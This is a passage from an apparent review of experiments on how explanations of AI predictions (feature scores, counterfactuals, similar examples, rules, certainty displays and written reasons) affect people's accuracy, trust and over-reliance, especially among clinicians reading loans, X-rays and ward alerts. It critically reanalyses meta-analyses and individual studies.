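The similar applicants in the loan study had no measurable effect, although they looked almost the same on the screen as the counterfactual ones. Participants saw the AI's prediction for each similar applicant, but not whether that prediction had been right. The four experiments that tested examples differed in this respect:

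| Experiment | What people saw about each example | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, van der Waa and colleagues | The advice, which had proved correct | People probably followed it more |
| Income and professions, Chen and colleagues | The AI's prediction and the true answer | People did as well as without AI |
| Birds, Casolin and colleagues | A photograph without a label | People gave up more correct answers |
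| Loans, Cau and Spano | The AI's prediction only | No measurable effect |

The only examples that protected people from wrong advice were those that could reveal the AI's past mistakes by including the true answers. The experiments differed in their tasks, participants and designs, so this comparison doesn't prove that the true answers made the difference. An experiment could easily test this by showing everyone the same similar cases and adding the true answers for half the participants. Until then, a hospital that shows similar patients should probably display both the model's prediction and the actual outcome for each one.

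Cau and Spano also describe an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and other colleagues. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more when it gave examples than when it gave feature scores or rules. This agrees with the insulin and bird experiments and suggests that the persuasive effect of examples is not limited to medicine or pictures.

### A second analysis of the loan data

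In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), Cau and Spano reanalysed some of the loan data together with data from another of their experiments, in which people screened job applicants. They call the analysis confirmatory, but it cannot independently confirm the loan results because it uses the same participants. It also leaves out counterfactuals.

One study compared feature scores with what it called model-centric explanations. These were summaries of the model's general behavior in the job task and anchor rules for individual applicants in the loan task. Most researchers would call the anchor rules local explanations. The loan half of the analysis therefore compares feature scores with rules.

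When the AI was right, people with feature scores had 1.46 times the odds of making the correct decision (p = 0.03). Cau and Spano describe this as a gain of about 6%, but their model implies 8 or 9 percentage points. High AI confidence again had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.8. Because these figures exclude cases in which the AI was wrong, the result may mean only that feature scores were more persuasive than the alternatives.

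For wrong predictions with low confidence, the effect of feature scores depended on need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. The scores reduced over-reliance among people low in this trait but increased it among people high in it. People who enjoy effortful thinking may use the scores to justify the AI's answer.

This result is too fragile to use for personalising explanations. It comes from 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.04). Only one of the eight loan applications had a wrong, low-confidence prediction, so every loan decision in this part of the analysis concerns that application. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, feature scores lowered over-reliance from 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but the coefficients in the table imply a fall from about 81% to 62% for the job task. The paper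 reports 146 loan participants, although two groups of 48 make 96.

### Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles

Single experiments of this size can easily miss small effects. Haag combined 33 of them, from 27 articles, to estimate how explanations affect accuracy. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered nine articles and did not compare types of explanation.

Haag included only experiments in which people made decisions that were either correct or incorrect, and a separate group received each kind of help. This excludes experiments like Chen and colleagues', in which the same people made decisions with and without AI. It also excludes experiments that asked people to predict the model's output, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence about how well people understand the model.

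The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted each result into a standardised difference, g, which is Cohen's d (a difference in standard deviations) with a small correction for sample size. The pooled effect is a weighted average:

pooled g = Σ wᵢgᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ (vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the uncertainty in result i due to its limited sample, and τ² is how much the true effects vary between experiments. More precise results get more weight, but the weights become more equal as the true effects vary more.

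| AI with explanations compared with | Participants | Pooled g | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

In the bird experiment, accuracy with the AI alone had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The effect of 0.52 for the prediction is therefore a gain of about 10 points, and the effect of 0.09 for adding the explanation is a gain of less than 2. Most of the benefit of an explained prediction therefore comes from the prediction. The gain from the explanation is also uncertain, since its interval runs from about 0.2 to 3 points.

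I² measures heterogeneity, which is the share of the variation between results that chance alone would not explain. It comes from a statistic called Q, which adds up how far the results lie from the pooled effect:

I² = (Q − df) ÷ Q

If chance were the only cause of variation, Q would be close to df, the number of results minus one. For the comparison with AI alone, Q is 133.48 and df is 67, which gives an I² of 50%. Removing five unusual results left the pooled effect almost unchanged at 0.10 but cut I² to 15%. Explanations may therefore have a small and fairly consistent effect in most experiments and a very different one in a few. Those few are worth examining because they may show when an explanation does substantial good or harm.

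### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Seventeen had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common problems were unclear methods of assigning people to groups and the exclusion of participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Gain from explanations over AI alone (g) | p |
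|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | < 0.01 |

The differences between these groups were significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled gain falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. The best-designed experiments therefore provide no clear evidence that adding an explanation to a prediction makes people more accurate. Haag found no such pattern in the comparison with no support, where the benefit was larger in the low-risk experiments (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

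The rating was somewhat lenient. Haag counted an experiment as low-risk if its only problem was that the researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance, because this is rarely done in some fields. The loan study shows why a plan matters, since its accuracy result for counterfactuals falls just short of significance only because the threshold was set at 0.01.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

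Haag compared feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations, with anchor rules in the counterfactual group. Explanation type was not a significant moderator, meaning the data did not clearly show that the effect depends on type. This result does not show that the types are interchangeable for a hospital choosing among them.

A hypothetical meta-analysis estimates the gain from feature scores at 0.05 (interval −0.05 to 0.15) and the gain from examples at 0.20 (interval −0.05 to 0.45). The difference is 0.15, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.42. It is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.28), but examples could still be much better than feature scores, or somewhat worse. To show that the two are equivalent, researchers would have to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions.

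The categories also combine explanations that may have opposite effects. If examples shown with their true answers help people reject wrong advice and examples without them make people follow it, the average for all examples could be close to zero. Averaging across tasks could also hide differences. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. If counterfactuals suit loan decisions and similar cases suit skin lesions, neither type would stand out in an average over both tasks.

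Differences between explanation types are also hard to separate from differences between experiments. If one team tests counterfactuals on loans and another tests feature scores on photographs, both the explanation type and the task change. Experiments that randomly assign people to different explanation types within one task avoid this problem, but they need to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.09 reliably would take about 1,900 people per group, compared with 48 in the loan study.

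Explanations that lead to similar accuracy can still differ in how they affect reliance. In the bird experiment, people who saw highlights and people who saw similar photographs were almost equally accurate, but the photographs group switched to correct suggestions more often and kept their own correct answers slightly less often. The two explanations would look equally good in a meta-analysis of accuracy, but a hospital might prefer one of them, because it matters whether the remaining mistakes come from ignoring good advice or from following bad advice.

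## Comparisons among clinicians

Clinicians can check an explanation against what they know about disease, so they may respond to it differently from the public. But few researchers have shown clinicians several types of explanation for the same kind of prediction, and most of those who did asked clinicians for their opinions instead of recording their decisions.

### Three explanations of one ward model

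Brown and colleagues asked nurses and physicians at two American university health systems to rate feature scores, counterfactuals and rules for their deterioration model. Sixty-two people started the survey and 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role.

All three explanations came from established methods applied to the real model. Integrated Gradients produced the feature scores, Anchors produced the rules, and CoMTE produced the counterfactuals. CoMTE replaces a patient's measurements with ones from other patients' records, changing as few features as possible, until the predicted risk falls below the alert threshold.

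For each of five patients, each clinician ranked the five features that most suggested danger, then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each explanation, they could change their ranking. They also rated, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), whether the explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, whether it had increased their understanding of how the model makes those predictions, and whether they understood the explanation itself.

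| Average after each explanation | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature scores ranked highest on every measure. All eight differences from the other two explanation types were statistically significant after Brown and colleagues adjusted for the patient, the order of the explanations and the clinicians' backgrounds.

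However, the differences were small. Feature scores led by about 0.2 points on the three ratings, equivalent to one answer in five moving from "neutral" to "agree somewhat". The choice of patient mattered about as much, as clinicians found the explanations for the third patient 0.24 points harder to understand than those for the first. Their attitude to AI may have mattered more, since each extra point of trust in medical AI at the start of the survey went with a 0.34-point rise in how well they understood the explanations.

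### Why the lead lost its significance

After the five patients, the clinicians rated each type of explanation once more, this time in general.

| Final rating | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules | Did feature scores lead significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 | No (p = 0.059 against each) |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 | No |
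| Explanations were understandable | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 | No |
| Influenced which features seemed important | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 | Yes (p = 0.034 and 0.021) |

After adjustment, the lead of feature scores in the trust ratings grew from 0.17 to 0.24 over counterfactuals and from 0.21 to 0.24 over rules, so the preference for them does not appear to have faded with experience. But each clinician now gave one rating per type instead of five, so the standard error roughly doubled, from 0.06 to 0.13, and the data were no longer precise enough to distinguish these differences from chance.

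The understandability of rules is an exception. Rules trailed feature scores by 0.22 points during the cases but by only 0.03 at the end. Clinicians may have found rules easier to understand after reading a few.

The explanation types differed much more in clinicians' written comments than in their ratings. Fifteen of 24 comments about feature scores were positive, compared with five of 25 about rules and four of 23 about counterfactuals. Fifteen of the comments about counterfactuals were negative, even though their average ratings were above neutral. People with strong opinions may be more likely to write comments, or clinicians may tend to agree mildly with any survey statement.

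### What the ward study leaves open

The feature-score charts contained more information than the other explanations, which may account for some of their lead. They showed the five highest-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. They averaged 5.6 features, against 3.8 for each of the other types.

The ranking task also suited feature scores, because clinicians had to list the five most important features and a chart of feature scores practically supplies that list. A counterfactual doesn't rank features, so a clinician may learn something about the patient from it without changing the list.

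The study also had no false alarms. Brown and colleagues took real patients from the top 5% of predicted risk and changed some of their values to raise the risk further. A physician then confirmed that the cases looked realistic and high-risk. More trust was a reasonable response to every alert, so an explanation that raised clinicians' trust in false alarms by the same amount would have scored just as well.

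Apart from the changes in ranking, every result is self-reported. No participant had to treat a patient or predict what the model would do next, and none rated the alert without an explanation. More than a third of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and they may have been those who found the explanations hardest. Participants may also have rated counterfactuals lower because CoMTE generated them, since another method could have produced simpler ones.

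Brown and colleagues recommend feature scores as the main explanation in clinical systems, with other types available. This seems a reasonable guide to what clinicians will accept, but it doesn't address safety. Their evidence for showing several types together is weaker, since only 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted that and only seven wanted all three. Many more preferred brief explanations. Thirty of 39 wanted only the few most important features, and 32 of 38 wanted a short rule instead of a full list of conditions.

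### Chest X-rays with boxes or typical images

A larger experiment in 2022 recorded the decisions of 220 physicians in the United States, who each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system called ChestAId. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most (82%) were still in training.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two displays. One group saw feature-based explanations, with boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The other group saw example-based explanations, which showed the patient's X-ray beside a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. Each physician received eight suggestions, of which six were correct and two were wrong.

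| ChestAId's advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Six correct and two wrong | 75.5% | 70.5% |

The last row is a weighted average. For boxes, it is 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5%.

When the advice was correct, boxes did clearly better than typical images (p < 0.001). When it was wrong, boxes did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Only 429 decisions involved wrong advice, so even if they were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 points in favour of typical images to 6 points in favour of boxes. Even if boxes were 11 points worse on wrong advice, they would still be about 3 points ahead overall at this mix of correct and wrong advice.

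Boxes helped much more on some X-rays than on others. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians with boxes identified a broken rib, compared with 46% of those with typical images. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. There was almost no difference for the case of pneumonia or for one of the two collapsed lungs. A likely reason is that a box around a broken rib shows the reader where to look, which an image of another patient's broken rib does not do.

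Experienced radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical images by hand, so the boxes marked the disease itself. Heatmaps from real networks often miss it or cover only part of it. The experiment is good evidence that an accurate location helps doctors more than a well-chosen example, but weaker evidence that Grad-CAM would do better than a prototype network. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so typical images may have helped a little, done nothing or caused harm.

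When the advice was correct, the benefit of boxes also depended on the reader and on the confidence that ChestAId displayed (p = 0.04). Physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes only when the confidence was 80% or more, and radiologists only when it was lower. The researchers suggest that non-specialists were easily swayed by confident boxes, while radiologists were wary of typical images shown with low confidence. But at high confidence the boxes also fitted the disease more tightly and the typical images were clearer, so the displayed percentage itself may not have been responsible.

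### "Simple trust"

The researchers also measured what they called simple trust, or "reliance without verification". It is the speed at which a physician moves towards the advice or away from it:

simple trust = percentage agreement with the advice ÷ seconds spent considering it

A physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 100 ÷ 10 = 10, and one who fully accepts it after 25 seconds scores 4. Disagreement counts as negative, so a physician who rejects the advice after 20 seconds scores −5.

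Simple trust was 1.32 points higher with boxes than with typical images (p = 0.048), and the difference was about the same whether the advice was correct or wrong. Physicians spent an average of 19 seconds on correct advice and 20 seconds on wrong advice with boxes, compared with about 23 seconds on either with typical images.

The measure has a weakness because quick agreement is not always careless. Checking a boxed rib can take a few seconds, while comparing two whole X-rays takes longer, so quick agreement with correct advice may mean that boxes made checking easier. This explanation is less convincing for wrong advice, which physicians with boxes also accepted faster. The researchers conclude that boxes may reduce the neglect of good advice while increasing over-reliance on bad advice. Their accuracy figures are consistent with this but don't prove it.

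Physicians did not notice that the displays affected them differently. Both groups rated the advice about equally useful, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on their confidence in their diagnoses. A survey like Brown and colleagues' would have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

### Rules and examples in two earlier studies

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs et al., 2021) compared rules with feature scores for clinicians choosing an antidepressant. It had more participants than Brown and colleagues' study, but its explanations did not describe an actual model's predictions. Brown and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the AI is wrong, which their own study could not test.

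Du and colleagues (2022), in *The role of XAI in advice-taking from a clinical decision support system*, compared feature contributions with examples. Brown and colleagues list the study among earlier evidence that feature scores are more influential than counterfactuals and increase trust and understanding more, but Du and colleagues call the alternative "example-based" in their title. Both descriptions could be right if the examples were counterfactual patients. In that case, the study would offer little guidance to a hospital that wants to show similar past patients.

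### Preferences depend on the alternatives

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, offered clinicians a different choice. Their model read the notes that doctors write when a patient enters intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The 32 participants, 25 of them nurses, saw four explanations:

- words highlighted by LIME
- words highlighted according to the model's attention weights, which show how strongly a language model links words to its output
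- the three most similar past patients who had the predicted outcome
- written reasons for and against the prediction, produced by a separate language model

Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 people complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

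Showing similar patients was the least popular choice for real clinical work, but more participants said it increased trust than said the same of either kind of highlighting. Hou and Wang see this as a sign that clinicians want evidence as well as reasons. The paper also gives similar patients an average rank of 4 out of 4 for clinical use. That would mean that every participant ranked them last, which is hard to reconcile with the five or so first choices that did not go to the other methods.

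Each participant saw only one example of each explanation, so a well-matched past patient or a badly highlighted note could have decided the ranking. Hou and Wang had also checked the examples for obvious errors beforehand. All the similar patients had the predicted outcome, so none of them could have cast doubt on the prediction.

Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, showed 12 mock-up screens to only six Dutch paediatricians. The screens explained the diagnosis of a fictional seven-year-old girl with signs of ADHD. One displayed evidence for and against the diagnosis, another gave a rule, and others showed counterfactuals, similar cases or the system's past performance.

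The screen that compared the girl with other cases was the only one that all six paediatricians agreed would improve their decisions. This is weak evidence for showing clinicians similar cases. If 60% of all paediatricians would agree about any given screen, the chance that all six would agree about a particular one is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If opinions about the 12 screens are independent, the chance that at least one screen would win all six votes is about 44%. The paper's discussion also attributes the unanimous vote to a display of a typical case, which was on a different screen.

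Before seeing the designs, the paediatricians had said what they would want from a system. All of them considered it important to know:

- what information the system used
- the evidence for and against the diagnosis
- which other diagnoses were possible
- how certain the system was, and what would make it more certain
- how well it had performed on similar cases

They expected to need less explanation as they got to know the system. They thought evidence and certainty would stay important, but that the diagnoses of similar patients would matter less.

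### Surgeons preferred to see certainty

Surgeons also favored seeing the AI's certainty. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries. The AI system outlines structures on the video during operations on the pituitary, a small gland at the base of the brain, close to major arteries. The surgeons saw one still image with five possible additions to the outlines. They rated each addition, then ranked the five along with the plain outlines.

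| Addition to the outlines | Average rating out of 5 | Ranked significantly above plain outlines? |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 | Yes |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 | Yes |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 | Yes |
| Two most similar training images | 3.68 | No (p = 1.00) |
| Heatmap of important regions | 3.62 | No (p = 0.07) |

Surgeons said that the certainty map showed them where to take extra care. One complained that with the heatmap "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Others found three images on the screen confusing, or doubted that a scene the AI rated as similar would be similar in ways that matter to a surgeon.

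The heatmap and the similar images both scored well above the middle of the rating scale, but surgeons did not rank either significantly above having nothing added. Ratings alone would have made both look worthwhile. The ratings in the ward study could be misleading in the same way, because all three types scored above neutral but clinicians had no option without an explanation.

Khan and colleagues drew the displays by hand with made-up values, and the surgeons judged a single picture without operating. Unlike the four main types of explanation, a certainty score indicates how far to rely on a prediction but not why the model made it. It can persuade users even when the AI is wrong, as high displayed confidence did in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. The surgeons also raised a practical problem, with one asking, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?"

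These studies found different favourites because each offered a different selection of explanations. But clinicians have consistently liked rules less than feature scores when offered both. This was the result in the ward study, in Bergomi and colleagues' comparison of SHAP with decision trees, and in the interviews by Haas and colleagues, where ten of 15 participants ranked the anchor last.

### The 2026 imaging review

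In their review, Ud Din and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They selected 51 studies, with 861 participants in total, from 5,687 separate records. Nearly half of the studies (23) appeared in 2025.

| Type of explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Feature-based | 37 |
| Example-based | 11 |
| Concept-based | 6 |
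| Interpretable models | 4 |
| Measures of uncertainty | 2 |
| Rule-based | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 51 because some studies used several types. The next table covers only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
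| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Results were most often positive when clinicians rated an explanation's usefulness (91%) and least often positive for safety (33%). Only six studies covered safety, which is too few for a precise rate, but they do not support the common assumption that an explanation makes a system safer.

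The counts also weight all studies equally, so a survey of six doctors counts as much as one of 97. A gain counts as positive even if it could easily be due to chance, and for preference, "positive" means only that participants had a clear favourite. Ud Din and colleagues did not pool the results statistically because the studies were too different.

The reviewers rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and eight as low. The ratings add up to 52, so the reviewers seem to have counted one study twice. Thirty-three studies had ten participants or fewer, which probably explains most of the high ratings, given the review's cut-off of ten clinicians. Twenty-one studies collected only expert checks or opinions, without recording whether explanations changed what clinicians did. Only four took place in real or nearly real clinical work. None measured what happened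 to patients, and none followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the system.

### The case for examples and concepts

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations improve clinicians' opinions of AI but rarely their decisions, and that example-based and concept-based explanations show more promise. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas heatmaps can be viewed passively. They also argue that concepts fit the vocabulary specialists already use. Both ideas are plausible, but the studies supporting them are weak.

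| Study | Participants | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *Examples* | | |
| Mertes and colleagues | 118 | Nearly all were laypeople, and nobody made a diagnosis |
| Cabitza, Natali and colleagues | 16 | The gain in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.53) |
| Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues | 10 or 16 | Doctors saw opposing heatmaps |
| *Concepts* | | |
| Bashir and colleagues | 46 | Clinicians rated usefulness, with no test of improvement |
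| Hamm and colleagues | 7 | Readers also received the AI's prediction |
| Storås and colleagues | 5 | Doctors had no clear preference |

Of the eight low-risk studies, the review uses only the experiment by Mertes and colleagues as evidence for example-based explanations. It is also the only study in the review with separate groups randomly assigned to different explanations and a sample size calculated in advance. But only eight of the experiment's 118 participants reported experience in healthcare, and the review evidently counts all 118 among its 861 "clinicians". About one in eight of the 861 was therefore probably a layperson.

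The safety results don't separate the types either, once each study is listed by what clinicians saw:

| Study | What clinicians saw | Effect on safety, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Cabitza, Natali and colleagues | Similar X-rays without a prediction | Positive |
| Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues | Heatmaps for both diagnoses | Positive |
| Gallée and colleagues | Concept scores and prototypes | Mixed |
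| Natali and colleagues | Heatmaps | None |
| Bergomi and colleagues | SHAP, decision trees and a Bayesian network | Negative |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Probabilities and tumour locations | Negative |

In Gallée and colleagues' study, concept scores and prototypes raised clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions. The study should therefore count as a warning about concepts and examples, but the review discusses it among its evidence against feature-based explanations. The doctors in Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues' study saw heatmaps, but the review credits the study's success to examples. With both errors corrected, examples and heatmaps have one positive result each.

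Direct comparisons could settle the question, but Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are rare. They name research on prostate scans as a notable exception, although no group of radiologists in those studies used both heatmaps and concepts.

Feature-based explanations may also look worse because researchers have tested them more stringently. Their poor record on accuracy comes largely from experiments that compared a prediction alone with the same prediction plus a heatmap. Two similar experiments that the review does not include tested other types of explanation and had similar results. Adding prototypes did not significantly improve estimates of gestational age in Nicolson and colleagues' study, and adding dermatological concepts did not make the 116 participants in Chanda and colleagues' melanoma study significantly more accurate.

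The review also leaves out the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, perhaps because experts had made its explanations by hand. That experiment compared feature-based and example-based explanations, and had nearly twice as many participants as the largest study in the review. Its only significant difference in accuracy favoured the feature-based boxes.

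## Written explanations and language models

In Hou and Wang's study, nearly half the clinicians liked the reasons written by a large language model best. Such a model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, and it can give a fluent reason for almost any prediction. However, text is a format, not a fifth type of explanation. The invented ward patient's feature scores could appear as two bars on a chart or as the sentence "fast breathing added 9 points and raised lactate added 7". The rule could be a sentence or a flowchart, and the similar patients could be listed in a table or described in a paragraph.

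Developers already use text to present different types of explanation. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system that detects abnormal heart rhythms, for which a language model turned SHAP scores into short reports. Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The melanoma system that Chanda and colleagues tested in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) provides a written list of the melanoma characteristics it has detected. The list is a concept-based explanation of a diagnosis that follows a rule, since the system diagnoses melanoma whenever it detects at least two characteristics.

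Many comparisons of explanations are hard to interpret because they vary more than one thing at once. If clinicians prefer a written medical reason to a SHAP chart, they may like the wording, the type of explanation or some extra information in the text. To separate the effect of wording from that of type, researchers have to show the same content in two formats, and two types of explanation in the same format.

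### SHAP and occlusion, in charts and in words

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, came close to doing this. They explained the predictions of QCancer, a statistical tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, for fictitious patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet. They compared SHAP with a simpler feature-based method called occlusion, which resets one feature to a baseline value and leaves the others alone:

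occlusion score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

For the invented ward patient, respiratory rate scores 21 − 9 = 12 and lactate scores 21 − 11 = 10, compared with SHAP values of 9 and 7. Each occlusion score is easy to put into words, for example "with a normal respiratory rate, the risk would be 12 points lower". But both scores include the full 6 points for the combination, so they add up to 22 even though the patient is only 16 points above the baseline. The effect was much larger for one of the fictitious cancer patients, whose six displayed scores added up to about 108 points when her predicted risk was 31.9%.

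The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, saw SHAP as a chart and occlusion as either a chart or a list of sentences. Rago and colleagues did not include a text version of SHAP because they could not find a short sentence that described a SHAP value fairly. Participants rated each explanation from 0 to 10, and the table shows how much higher they rated occlusion than the SHAP chart.

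| Rating | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|
| Public: understanding | +0.04 (p = 0.85) | +0.80 (p = 0.001) |
| Public: trust | +0.39 (p = 0.07) | +0.46 (p = 0.009) |
| Students: understanding | +0.51 (p = 0.09) | +0.67 (p = 0.008) |
| Students: trust | +0.57 (p = 0.04) | +0.23 (p = 0.35) |

The left-hand column, where both explanations are charts, gives little support for the claim that people understand occlusion better than SHAP. The right-hand column alone would have suggested that they do. When only the format changed, from occlusion chart to occlusion text, the public's rating of their understanding rose by 1.06 points (p = 0.03), while the students' rating hardly changed (−0.09, p = 0.84). Wording therefore seems to have mattered for the public. Whether it matters for clinicians remains unclear, since the participants with training were students and only about half of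 them saw each occlusion format.

Rago and colleagues also tested understanding by asking participants which of four descriptions correctly defined the percentages they had just seen. For SHAP, about 32% of the public's answers and 24% of the students' were correct. For occlusion, the figures were 24% for the public and 39% for the students (all converted from the odds in the paper). Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing. People who felt that they understood the sentences mostly could not identify what the numbers meant, even though every explanation came with written instructions for reading it.

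This casts doubt on a reassuring finding from Haas and colleagues' interviews with heart specialists and nurses, most of whom called the chart intuitive after a brief explanation. Before the explanation, one clinician had admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and others had found the chart's labels unclear, but nobody asked the group to define a SHAP value afterwards.

### A clinical explanation instead of a SHAP chart

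*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision*, a 2025 experiment, varied the format and content of explanations together. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products used a decision support system to make decisions about six written cases. The system gave its result alone, its result with SHAP, or a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted its advice significantly more with the clinical explanation than with either alternative. Those who accepted more of the advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction, and to rate the system as easier to use.

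The result is useful for a developer who wants clinicians to use a system, and it suggests that a bare SHAP chart is a poor final product. It does not show that written explanations work better than charts, because a clinical explanation also adds medical reasoning that SHAP scores do not contain. Accepting advice helps patients only if the advice is right. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on respiratory failure measured how clinicians' accuracy changed when the advice was wrong. A similar test of clinical explanations would be more informative than another measure of acceptance.

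### The same reasons in four layouts

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment that varied the layout of explanations but kept their diagnostic content the same. In the study, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with a simulated conversational AI system, which presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with the key words highlighted. With each layout, every doctor judged five cases when the AI was reliable and five when it made more mistakes.

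| Layout | Correct diagnoses | Seconds per case, reliable AI | Seconds per case, less reliable AI | Trust out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 79 | 107 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 99 | 113 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 85 | 91 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 87 | 96 | 4.17 |

Layout had no significant effect on accuracy, but the cases were too easy to reveal one. The doctors chose from only three diagnoses and were right 95.5% of the time even with the less reliable AI, so they must have rejected nearly all of its wrong suggestions. On harder cases, doctors might still catch more errors with one layout than with another.

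Layout did affect speed, effort and trust. Doctors rated decision trees as taking the least mental effort, and they were fastest with them when the AI was reliable. When it was less reliable, they needed 28 seconds longer with the trees but only 6 seconds longer with the tables. They may have followed the branches to find where the reasoning went wrong, or the trees may have become confusing. Eight doctors preferred highlighted text, more than preferred any other layout, partly because chatbots had made it familiar. Trust varied by more than a point across layouts of the same reasons, a much wider gap than Brown and colleagues found between types of explanation. A study that compares types of explanation without controlling for layout could therefore easily measure the effect of layout instead.

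### Written reasons and wrong advice

The main risk of a fluent explanation is that it makes a wrong answer convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

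Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation correctly described the X-ray, which is separate from whether the suggested diagnosis was right. An explanation may correctly describe a hazy patch in the lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia, or it may support a correct diagnosis of pneumonia by describing a patch that isn't there.

Averaged over all the X-rays, the four displays led to similar accuracy. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right from wrong advice:

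- When the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.
- When the AI was wrong but the text was mostly true of the X-ray, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.
- When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heatmaps, because they followed the AI anyway.

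All three results are consistent with text making people agree with the AI more, whatever the quality of the text. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% with the other displays. The gap is modest, and the differences were significant at the 0.05 level before adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Heatmaps, by contrast, helped when a good map supported a correct suggestion or a poor map helped users recognize a wrong one. In those cases, showing a heatmap with text led to accuracy 7.1 points higher than text alone and 4.5 points higher than a heatmap alone. But a poor map beside a correct suggestion, or a good map beside a wrong one, reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. A hospital can't choose to have only the helpful combinations, so whether to show both formats depends on how often a system's explanations are good when its predictions are good.

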